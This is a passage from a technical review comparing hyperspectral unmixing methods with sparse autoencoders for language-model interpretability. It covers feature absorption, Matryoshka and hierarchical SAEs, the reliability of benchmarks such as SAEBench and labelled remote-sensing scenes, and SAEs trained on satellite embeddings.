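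BLUTH adds endmembers by trying to split each existing one in a separate copy of the network and keeping the split that reduces the error most. It stops at a number the analyst chose, so it doesn't estimate how many endmembers there are. Its advantage is that the endmembers are nested, so an analyst who asks for too many can still read the abundance of vegetation, for example, at a higher level. Bundles of spectra also let the analyst choose a level, but there are only two.

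Jasper Ridge is usually described with four endmembers: trees, water, dirt and road. The hierarchy shows further divisions at four levels, and some of the finest spectra differ only subtly. About half of the methods in the comparison missed the road or the dirt, while BLUTH found all four endmembers. However, the scene is not an independent test of BLUTH, because Garrett and colleagues had used it to choose how strongly to correct for brightness. With full correction, BLUTH's road spectrum was 34 degrees from the reference, compared with 3.5 degrees at the chosen setting.

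The tests covered 12 versions of the methods on remote scenes with hand-made labels and on two laboratory scenes with known proportions. A method counted as missing an endmember if its estimated spectrum was over 10 degrees further from the reference than the best method's estimate.

| Method | Missed in remote scenes, out of 27 | Missed in laboratory scenes, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| BLUTH | 4 | 0 |
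| BLUTH with two extra endmembers | 1 | 0 |
| SAPPA, no hierarchy | 3 | 1 |
| EDAA, no hierarchy | 3 | 4 |
| DC-DNMF, hierarchy without the new constraint | 15 | 4 |

The BLUTH rows are for the version whose endmembers are weighted averages of pixels. EDAA is the archetypal method of Zouaoui and colleagues.

DC-DNMF has almost the same objective as BLUTH, but its poor results may not be due only to its missing sum constraint, because it also lacks BLUTH's rule that endmembers must come from the pixels. Every method with such a rule missed fewer endmembers than every method without one, and SAPPA, which chooses actual pixels and has no hierarchy, did as well as BLUTH. The abundances in the laboratory scenes are better evidence for BLUTH, because its versions ranked first and second for every endmember. The row with two extra endmembers is hard to judge because none of the competing methods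 received extra endmembers.

Still, one laboratory scene shows why extra endmembers can help. With four endmembers, BLUTH assigned shadows to moss and combined sticks with moss. With six, it split the moss endmember into one for moss and one for shadow.

BLUTH is slow to train, taking about three hours on the small Samson scene and over a day on Washington, DC. Growing a dictionary of 4,096 atoms the same way would require training about 8.4 million copies of the network.

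### Feature splitting

As an SAE's dictionary grows, a latent for mathematics may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE for Gemma 2 with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". They detect such splits by adding latents to a classifier one at a time and checking whether each clearly improves its accuracy.

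Splitting would matter less if a larger dictionary only added detail to a smaller one. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the smaller SAE, which showed that it had been missing features. Others could only replace similar latents already there. When the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents added missing features.

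Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. Many atoms broke down into simpler ones. In earlier work with this method, a latent for Einstein split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the latents of large ones often aren't basic units. They suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, much as an analyst chooses the number of endmembers.

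### Why a child latent absorbs its parent

Sometimes a general latent remains but stops firing in particular cases. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is the word "short", which never occurs without the first. Their directions, w_S and w_short, have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when active. An SAE with the true directions as its two atoms needs both latents to reconstruct "short". It could instead learn these atoms:

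atom 1 = w_S

atom 2 = (w_S + w_short) / √2

Now atom 2 alone reconstructs "short" exactly, with a coefficient of 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent does not activate. Other words that start with S still use atom 1. If the parent feature is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the average number of active latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the average L1 penalty from 0.30 to 0.27.

Reconstruction is perfect either way, so even a tiny penalty favours absorption. Absorption works only because the child never appears without its parent. An input with just w_short would need a coefficient of −1 on atom 1, and SAE coefficients can't be negative.

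Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent no longer fired when the child was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma 2. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's atom, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing that direction from its atom also removed the latent's effect on the model's spelling.

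Absorption occurred in every SAE tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. All the evidence on language models comes from one task, identifying first letters.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues disagree that absorbing latents are children of the latent they replace. They describe absorption as an overlap between two concepts in which the SAE uses the more specific one. In their analysis, none of the absorbing latents lay inside the parent latent, and 99.99% didn't contain it either. This result is partly built into the comparison, since an absorbing latent by definition fires where the parent latent doesn't.

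They also show that a latent can be silent for reasons other than absorption. A probe correctly classified 243 Indonesian verbs with the prefix "meN-" that the parent latent missed, but only 6 of them were absorbed. The language model encoded the first letters of these verbs weakly.

### Too much or too little sparsity

A stronger penalty can also cause the opposite problem, in which the children disappear into the parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case and calculate when it happens. Suppose k children are active, and each consists of a shared direction plus its own part of length α, with these parts at right angles. Using all k child latents costs kλ, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the parent costs λ plus an error of kα². The parent alone is cheaper when

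λ > α² k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. The threshold predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 of *HiPACE*'s synthetic settings.

The fixed K of a TopK SAE can cause errors even without a hierarchy. Suppose features A and B are at right angles. A third of inputs contain only A, a third only B and a third both, always at strength 1. With K = 1 and two latents, the true directions give a mean squared error of 0.33, because the SAE has to drop a feature whenever both are present. The best pair of directions gives an error of 0.13, but one of them is tilted about 32 degrees from its true feature towards the other.

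With K = 2, the true directions reconstruct everything, but so do many wrong ones, such as two atoms that each lean outwards by 10 degrees. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, would do better, because with an average of 1.33 only the true directions give zero error. But the analyst would have to know that average beforehand.

On real activations, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active latents tended to miss words that began with the target letter, while those with many tended to fire on words that didn't. The best balance was at about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. They advise against treating these values as optimal because the results also varied by letter.

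### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train dictionaries of several sizes inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first 100 latents might have to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 1,000, then all of them. The main part of the loss adds up the errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + …

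where x̂_i is the reconstruction from the first m_i latents.

This strongly discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. The squared error at that size is 1 if the latent fires on "short" and 2 if it doesn't. Since "short" makes up 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss and reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.029 times its weight. It would lower the total loss only with a weight above 1.7. In the ordinary toy SAE of Chanin and colleagues, absorption appeared with a weight of 0.00003.

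The remedy has a drawback, because the small dictionary also reconstructs "short" better if the parent's atom tilts towards the child. With equal weight on both dictionary sizes and no sparsity penalty, the best parent atom in this example is 7 degrees away from the true parent direction. Bussmann and colleagues found small overlaps of this kind in their toy experiment, although the Matryoshka SAE otherwise recovered the true features and the ordinary SAE didn't.

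They also tested small language models trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones and slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that they also did well at removing chosen concepts but don't fully solve these problems.

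### Would a sum constraint prevent absorption?

Matryoshka SAEs and BLUTH both train coarse and fine levels together and require the coarse level to reconstruct the data by itself. But a larger Matryoshka dictionary keeps the earlier latents and adds new ones, whereas each level of BLUTH has a complete set of endmembers. Only BLUTH specifies which components belong to which parent and makes their amounts add up.

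An SAE could use the same rule. The coarse level would have a latent for "starts with S", and the fine level would have one for "short" and one for all other words that start with S. The coarse latent's strength would have to equal the sum of the two fine latents' strengths, so it would always be active when "short" is. The fine level would still merge the two directions into w_S + w_short, as in absorption, but this would be harmless because the coarse latent's strength would remain correct.

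Several features of language would make this difficult:

- "Short" is both a word with S and an adjective, while the unmixing hierarchy gives each child only one parent.
- The "short" latent in Gemma 2 fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so a plain sum would exaggerate "starts with S". The sum would need a weight for each child.
- A child feature may be stronger than its parent. An activation of 0.5 w_S + w_short has no exact solution with nonnegative coefficients on w_S and w_S + w_short.

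Nobody appears to have tested this constraint in a published SAE. The closest designs use weaker or different links between levels. For example, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) runs a small SAE for dog breeds only when the "dog" latent is active, so the parent can't be completely silent when a child fires. With an L1 penalty, though, the parent could still fire very weakly while the child's atom carried most of the parent's direction, which a sum constraint would prevent.

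*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar activation rule with a condition on how parent and child features contribute to the reconstruction. The paper reports that its SAE learns parent-child pairs much better than earlier SAEs and performs about as well as they do on several standard benchmarks.

Artificial data would allow a direct test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) can generate hierarchical features, with the child's strength either independent of the parent's or scaled in proportion to it. A sum constraint should work better with scaled strengths, because a child is then less likely to be strong when its parent is weak. Comparing the constraint on both kinds of data with a rule that only requires the parent to be active whenever the child is would show whether making the amounts add up has any further benefit.

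## Benchmarks without ground truth

The true abundances or features are known for synthetic data, but not for most hyperspectral scenes or for large language models. Researchers in both fields therefore rely on substitutes for ground truth, such as another algorithm's output, reconstruction error or performance on a later task. A method can score well against any of these without finding the right components.

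### How Zhu labelled the standard scenes

Unmixing researchers have tested their methods on the same few small images for years. *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* explains that labelling a scene takes considerable time and expertise. Zhu had already labelled three of its four test scenes (Samson, Jasper Ridge and Urban), as well as Cuprite, for *Hyperspectral Unmixing* nine years earlier.

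| Scene | Pixels | Bands kept | Reference endmembers | Reference abundances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 95 × 95 | 156 | Soil, tree, water | Calculated |
| Jasper Ridge | 100 × 100 | 198 | Road, soil, water, tree | Calculated |
| Urban, in Texas | 307 × 307 | 162 | 4, 5 or 6, in three versions | Calculated |
| Cuprite | 250 × 190 | 188 | 12 minerals | None |

Zhu chose the list of materials by consulting earlier papers or looking at the image. The reference spectra for most scenes came from pixels that looked pure, while those for Cuprite came from the USGS library.

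A person can't see whether a pixel contains 30% or 40% grass, so Zhu calculated the abundances. With the endmembers M fixed, this means solving for each pixel

minimise ‖y − M a‖²

subject to a ≥ 0 and a total of 1

Zhu also suggests using existing unmixing methods for this step, with their sparsity or spatial penalties. The checks on the resulting maps are mostly visual. The maps should resemble those in earlier papers and make sense for the scene, and pixels with similar spectra should have similar abundances. If the maps fail these checks, the analyst changes the endmembers, the algorithm or its settings and tries again.

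The reference abundances are therefore the output of another unmixing algorithm, and a new method scores well partly by agreeing with it. In the earlier pixel at (0.50, 0.54), where light bounced between two materials, each material covered half the pixel, but constrained least squares gave 55% and 45%. If a benchmark used those estimates as labels, a linear method with the right endmembers would have no measured error, while a bilinear method that found the true 50% would have a measured error of 0.05.

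Taking reference spectra from pixels may also favour methods that build their endmembers from pixels. In the comparison by Garrett and colleagues, EDAA builds its endmembers this way and DC-DNMF doesn't. EDAA missed far fewer endmembers than DC-DNMF in the hand-labelled scenes, but both missed the same number in the laboratory scenes. Biased labels would produce this pattern, but the laboratory scenes contain too few endmembers to establish whether they did.

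### Spectral angle and abundance error

The usual measure of an endmember's accuracy is the spectral angle distance, the angle between the reference spectrum m and the estimate m̂:

angle = arccos( m · m̂ / (‖m‖ ‖m̂‖) )

For abundances, it is the root mean square error:

error = √(average of (â − a)²)

If the estimated abundances for the toy pixel P are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the reference abundances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this error is 0.041. *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* instead divides the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared reference abundances, which gives 0.013. For either measure, the software first has to match each estimated endmember to a reference one. The package behind *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing* does this with the Hungarian algorithm, which researchers also use to match SAE latents.

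The angle ignores brightness, which affects the abundances. For example, the library spectrum for B that was 20% too bright has an angle of zero from the true spectrum but still distorts the abundances. Something similar may have happened on Samson in the 2026 benchmark. SiVM's endmembers were slightly closer to the reference than those of the neural network A2SAN, but the relative abundance error was 0.438 for SiVM with constrained least squares and 0.014 for A2SAN.

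Rankings can also depend on the choice of labels. Zhu tested several versions of nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) on Urban with all three sets of labels. Each cell below gives the mean spectral angle, then the mean abundance error.

| Reference endmembers | Plain NMF | With an L1 penalty | With a square-root penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.6°, 0.184 | 18.2°, 0.203 | 13.0°, 0.275 |
| 5 | 28.4°, 0.264 | 23.6°, 0.205 | 5.5°, 0.287 |
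| 6 | 28.5°, 0.246 | 26.8°, 0.228 | 7.0°, 0.260 |

The square-root version estimated the spectra best and the abundances worst in every row. The best abundances came from plain NMF when there were four endmembers and from the L1 version when there were five or six. A paper that reported only one measure on one set of labels could make any of the three look best.

### Checks that reveal little about mixed pixels

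*Unmixing urban hyperspectral imagery with a Gaussian mixture model on endmember variability* (Zhou, Wetherley and Gader, 2018) objects that many popular scenes, including Cuprite, lack validated endmembers and abundances, and criticises three common workarounds.

Comparing estimated endmembers with a spectral library is unreliable because of library mismatch. Comparing abundances with a map that assigns each region to one material is a weak test of unmixing, because many images with such maps have pixels about a metre wide, and most of those pixels are pure. Suppose 90% of an image's pixels are pure and the rest are half one material and half another. A classifier that assigns each pixel entirely to one of the materials in it can't unmix, but its average absolute error for those two materials would be only 0.05. Developing algorithms on these images also encourages smooth, sparse maps, whether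 or not such maps suit other scenes.

The remaining check is reconstruction error, which Zhou and colleagues say depends more on a model's complexity than on its accuracy. Adding an endmember can never raise the lowest achievable error, because the model can set the new endmember's abundance to zero. With noisy data, the addition almost always lowers the error, even if the endmember matches no real material. The ice mixtures and the models of spectral variability showed the same conflict between a close fit and correct abundances.

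### Abundances from finer images

Zhou and colleagues built an independent reference from 1-metre-resolution aerial photographs of 64 plots around Santa Barbara, California, each 180 metres square. They used software and manual corrections to divide the photographs into grass, dry vegetation, pavement, roof, soil and tree, and checked the result against Google Earth. They then unmixed hyperspectral images of the same plots, with pixels of about 16 and 4 metres, and compared each material's total share with its share in the photographs.

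They also made artificial versions of the plots. They estimated abundances from the real images, kept the three largest in each pixel, and mixed randomly chosen library spectra linearly in those proportions. The table shows the average absolute errors in the plot totals.

| Method | Real, 16 m | Real, 4 m | Artificial, 16 m | Artificial, 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESMA | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.046 |
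| Gaussian mixtures | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Normal compositional model, by sampling | 0.135 | 0.098 | 0.024 | 0.030 |

Of the six methods tested, the sampling method was the best on both sets of artificial images and the worst on both sets of real ones. Testing on artificial images alone would not have revealed its poor performance on real images. The underlying model may not be the cause, because another implementation with one Gaussian per material had an error of only 0.075 on the real 16-metre images.

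The reference has its own errors. The photographs and the hyperspectral images may not line up exactly, and a shift of one 16-metre pixel would replace about 9% of a plot. Errors in different pixels can also cancel in the totals, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this may have helped the sampling method on the artificial images.

Another remedy is to put known objects in the scene. For the DLR HySU dataset of 2021, the German Aerospace Center laid out targets of known size and photographed them from the air. If a plastic sheet 1 metre square is imaged with 2-metre pixels, its abundances in the surrounding pixels should add up to 0.25 wherever the pixel boundaries fall. The laboratory mixtures described earlier give even more control, but they lack the atmosphere and the variety of a real landscape.

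### Why linear scenes favour linear methods

Artificial scenes usually follow the linear mixing model exactly, apart from added noise. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* describes a typical procedure in which the analyst divides an image into 64 blocks, fills each with one material from the USGS library, and blurs the boundaries. The analyst then replaces any pixel that is still more than 80% one material with an equal mixture of two, mixes the spectra linearly, and adds noise.

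If a benchmark contains only linearly mixed scenes, a linear method's central assumption is true by construction, and a nonlinear method's extra flexibility can only fit noise. For example, the method for the Fan model that Dobigeon and colleagues tested did poorly on linear data. It would score poorly on such a benchmark even if it were intended for forests, where mixing can be nonlinear.

The blurring probably also favours methods that assume neighbouring pixels are similar. Zhou and colleagues tried adding this assumption on the Santa Barbara plots, and it helped on some images and hurt on others.

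### Artificial activations with known features

Researchers who test SAEs on artificial activations face the same issue, since those activations are usually sums of fixed directions, as an SAE assumes. Because the data already suit the method, success is only weak evidence that it works on real networks, and failure is a more serious result.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found such failures. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, the ordinary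 TopK SAE, recovered 99.9% of the features.

When some features were much rarer than others, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, largely the most common ones. Rare features contribute little to the total variance, so missing them hardly affects the reconstruction.

The task was very hard because the data had only 100 dimensions. By the compressed-sensing rule from earlier, finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes on the order of 20 × ln(160), or about 102. For one of the team's SAEs on a real language model, with 73,728 latents and 160 active at a time, the same formula gives about 980, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. Still, the synthetic task was possible, since TopK succeeded when the features were equally common. On the separate SynthSAEBench data, with 20 active latents, TopK again did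 best, with an average cosine of 0.644 between each true feature and its nearest atom. BatchTopK averaged only 0.322, although it explained 80% of the variance.

Models trained on board games are a compromise between artificial and real networks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites tests on chess and Othello models, for which researchers know the position of every piece. These positions provide an independent measurement of the input, like a finer image of the ground, but a model may represent the board differently from how people describe it.

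### The metrics in SAEBench

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models, comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. Besides reconstruction, it includes these measures:

- **Sparse probing:** a simple classifier has to predict a property, such as the language of a text, from one or a few latents.
- **Automated interpretation:** one language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires.
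- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** the evaluator removes the latents most important to a classifier for one profession, for example, and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** the evaluator trains a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data in which every doctor is male, and checks how much bias disappears after removing the latents for gender.
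- **RAVEL:** the evaluator tries to change one fact about a thing by editing latents while leaving other facts alone.

Automated interpretation is like using calculated abundances to evaluate unmixing, because both test one model's output against another's. Agreement shows that a latent's description predicts when the latent fires, but not that the network uses the latent as a unit.

Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench's absorption test, checked the metrics on artificial data. The check used 35 SAEs, covering five kinds at seven sparsity levels, each with 4,096 latents for 16,384 known features. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and how closely the SAE's atoms matched the true directions. A reliable metric should have a high positive correlation regardless of how many latents the evaluator uses.

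| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. Even with the usual 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth better, but with 16 latents almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Easy classification tasks hide differences between SAEs, just as pure pixels hide differences between unmixing methods.

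Chanin tested the same SAE five times with different random seeds, using real activations from Gemma 2. For TPP with 50 latents, two single-run scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, although the average score was only 0.094. In a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough. Scores on TPP and SCR with 500 latents also fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

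Telling similar SAEs apart was harder still. Among four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 metrics differed more between variants than chance could easily explain. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, so the most repeatable metrics include the ones that did badly at detecting missing features in the artificial tests. Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR and using more datasets for the other metrics.

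### Randomised networks

A random baseline shows what score a method can get without the structure it is supposed to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. They reported that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models, across model sizes and layers. The later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, makes the weaker claim that scores are similar "in many settings".

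A comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from Karvonen and other researchers, who accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated interpretation method. The commenter also suggests that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Even a random network usually gives different words different activations, so an SAE could have a latent for one word, which a language model could easily describe.

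Random changes would do much less harm in remote sensing. If a faulty sensor replaced every reading with a random but fixed weighted sum of all the bands, the pixels would normally still form a simplex with the same abundances. The map would still show the lake and the road, so it would serve its purpose of describing the ground. An SAE is meant to describe the network, so a latent that would also appear in a network with random weights is poor evidence about what the network learned.

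### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixes all the atoms at random directions and trains only the rest, and another fixes the encoder weights. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets each atom move but keeps its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2, with 160 active latents:

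| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

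The gap between the baselines and the trained SAE is larger than that conclusion might suggest. No single baseline comes close on every measure, and SAEs with fully frozen atoms reconstruct much less. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at one-latent probing in 21, and on RAVEL in 20. With only three runs of each SAE, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

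The soft-frozen atoms can also move more than their name suggests. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, while unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start would almost never put an atom within reach of a particular feature's exact direction, but the atom can still learn to move partway towards it. With the limit tightened to 0.95, the atom could still reach a cosine of about 0.31. Under that limit, the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681.

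Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for them. With one latent, the frozen encoder achieved 62% of the trained SAE's improvement over the 0.5 probing accuracy expected from guessing. Part of this improvement comes from having many latents to choose from. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.09, more than four times the typical value. The frozen encoder did much worse on automated interpretation, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

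Unmixing studies could use similar baselines. Zhu's comparison of five methods on 15 images has none, though it would take little computation to choose random pixels as endmembers and estimate the abundances by constrained least squares. If most pixels in a scene were pure, this baseline might do well, which would suggest that the scene was too easy.

### Comparison with simpler tools

A more practical test is whether SAEs help with a later task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests classification from activations under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, classifiers based on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations when there were few examples, wrong labels or different test data.

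Chanin also cites AxBench, in which SAEs were worse at steering a model than a written instruction or the difference between two average activations. A team at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did poorly on a safety-related classification task and gave SAE research a lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply on steering, a paper whose title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

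These comparisons test how well each method detects a known property, which is a narrower question than whether the features are real. Logistic regression uses labelled examples of the property it has to detect, while an SAE learns its dictionary without labels. A remote-sensing analyst with thousands of labelled pixels of asphalt would probably also map asphalt better with a classifier than with blind unmixing. Blind methods are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and a fair test of that use would count the correct discoveries they lead to.

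### Intervening on the network

Researchers can change one part of a neural network's activation and let the network continue from there. A similar experiment is rarely possible in remote sensing, since an analyst can't remove the road from a pixel and photograph the same ground again.

RAVEL is based on this idea. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, the evaluator encodes the word "Paris" and replaces some of its latents with the values for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

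As the table of baselines shows, the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one on this test. Deeper in the same model, the trained SAE and all the frozen ones scored nearly the same, from 0.491 to 0.512. One possible reason is that RAVEL learns from examples which latents to swap. With tens of thousands to choose from, it may find a combination that works even if no single latent corresponds to "country".

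In a stricter experiment, researchers would choose one latent from its description, predict the effect of changing it, and only then run the network. It would also need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction or, as in Levinson's steering experiments, a random group of latents.

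## Sparse autoencoders applied to satellite embeddings

An SAE trained on satellite data is easier to check than one trained on a language model, because maps show what is on the ground at almost every pixel. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) used maps to check SAEs trained on two sets of Earth embeddings, vectors that a neural network computes to summarise a place. Like unmixing, this work starts from pixels, but it decomposes vectors computed by a network, as interpretability research does.

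### Embeddings in place of spectra

AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, gives every 10-metre square of land a vector of 64 numbers per year. The network takes in a year of optical and radar images, including the surrounding pixels. In training, it also predicted climate data, elevation and land-cover maps from the vector. Tessera, from the University of Cambridge, gives each square 128 numbers and doesn't use the surrounding pixels. Jaffer, Feng and colleagues (*TESSERA*, 2025) trained it to produce similar vectors from different random samples of one pixel's observations during the year.

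Unlike a band of a spectrum, a dimension of an embedding doesn't measure a single physical quantity. Google warns that AlphaEarth's dimensions can't be interpreted separately, and *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) reports that one dimension correlates with both vegetation greenness (0.77) and radar echo strength (0.63). Even so, *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) reports that 2 to 12 dimensions were enough to reach 98% of the baseline accuracy for a land-cover class.

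Satellite embeddings also differ in geometry from reflectance spectra, which all lie on one side of the origin. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) gives every embedding vector length 1 and trains the vectors to spread evenly over the sphere.

Embeddings also don't necessarily mix the way light does. Suppose pure water and pure forest have AlphaEarth vectors at right angles. Their 80:20 average has length 0.82, so it can't be the vector of a real pixel, which always has length 1. At best, the vector of a pixel that is 80% water points in the same direction as the average. Its weights are then 0.97 and 0.24, and the analyst has to divide each by their total to recover the fractions. Google calls the vectors "designed to be linearly composable", but this refers to averaging the embeddings of several pixels, not to how the network embeds a single mixed pixel. Averaging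 also loses information. *From Pixels to Patches* (Corley, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries recording more than the mean improved classification in new regions by up to 6%.

Tessera comes closer to linear mixing. During training, Jaffer and colleagues blend the observations of two pixels in random proportions and penalise the network if its output isn't a blend of the two pixels' separate outputs in the same proportions. *TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps this penalty. In the original version, however, the penalty applies to a 16,384-dimensional output that the team discards after training, so the 128 numbers that users receive may still mix nonlinearly.

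### Reconstruction with 16 active latents

Benson and colleagues sampled 210,000 patches of land from around the world, each 640 by 640 metres, and used about half for training and half for testing. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs. The reference models have 1,024 atoms, with an average of 16 active per pixel.

They compared these with the raw dimensions, principal component analysis (PCA), NMF and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. They also included a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen random decoder, a baseline that Korznikov and colleagues had used on language models. The table shows how much variance each method explains with about 16 components per pixel.

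| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| 16 raw dimensions | 32.5% | 12.4% |
| PCA or ICA, same 16 components for every pixel | 69.6% | 51.9% |
| NMF | 68.4% | 50.3% |
| PCA, best 16 components for each pixel | 88% | 72% |
| Frozen random decoder | 77.5% | 53.4% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 93.4% | 82.8% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 97.3% | 91.9% |

On AlphaEarth, BatchTopK leaves 2.7% of the variance unexplained, about an eighth of what the frozen decoder leaves. Part of its advantage over ordinary PCA comes from choosing different components for each pixel. When PCA can do this too, it leaves 12% unexplained, about four times as much as BatchTopK's learned dictionary.

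The atoms may still be wrong, as BatchTopK's were in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. Here, as in that test, the number of dimensions is close to the number needed. By the compressed-sensing rule, finding 16 active features among 1,024 takes on the order of 16 × ln(1,024/16) ≈ 67 dimensions, and AlphaEarth has 64. Real embeddings may be easier to decompose, because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions.

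The 2.7% of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained could also matter more than it seems, because only about 9% of AlphaEarth's variance lies within patches, with the other 91% between them. If all of the SAE's error fell within patches, it would amount to 30% of the variance there.

### Latents and concept groups

To find out what the latents respond to, Benson and colleagues used 14 maps of land cover, land use, soil, landforms and similar properties. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups, such as forest, water and cropland. For each latent and class, they calculated the chance that a random pixel in the class activates the latent more strongly than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the latent does not distinguish the class from other pixels. They counted a latent as aligned with a group if it scored at least 0.65 or at most 0.35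 on any class in the group. A low score means the latent tends to be inactive on that class.

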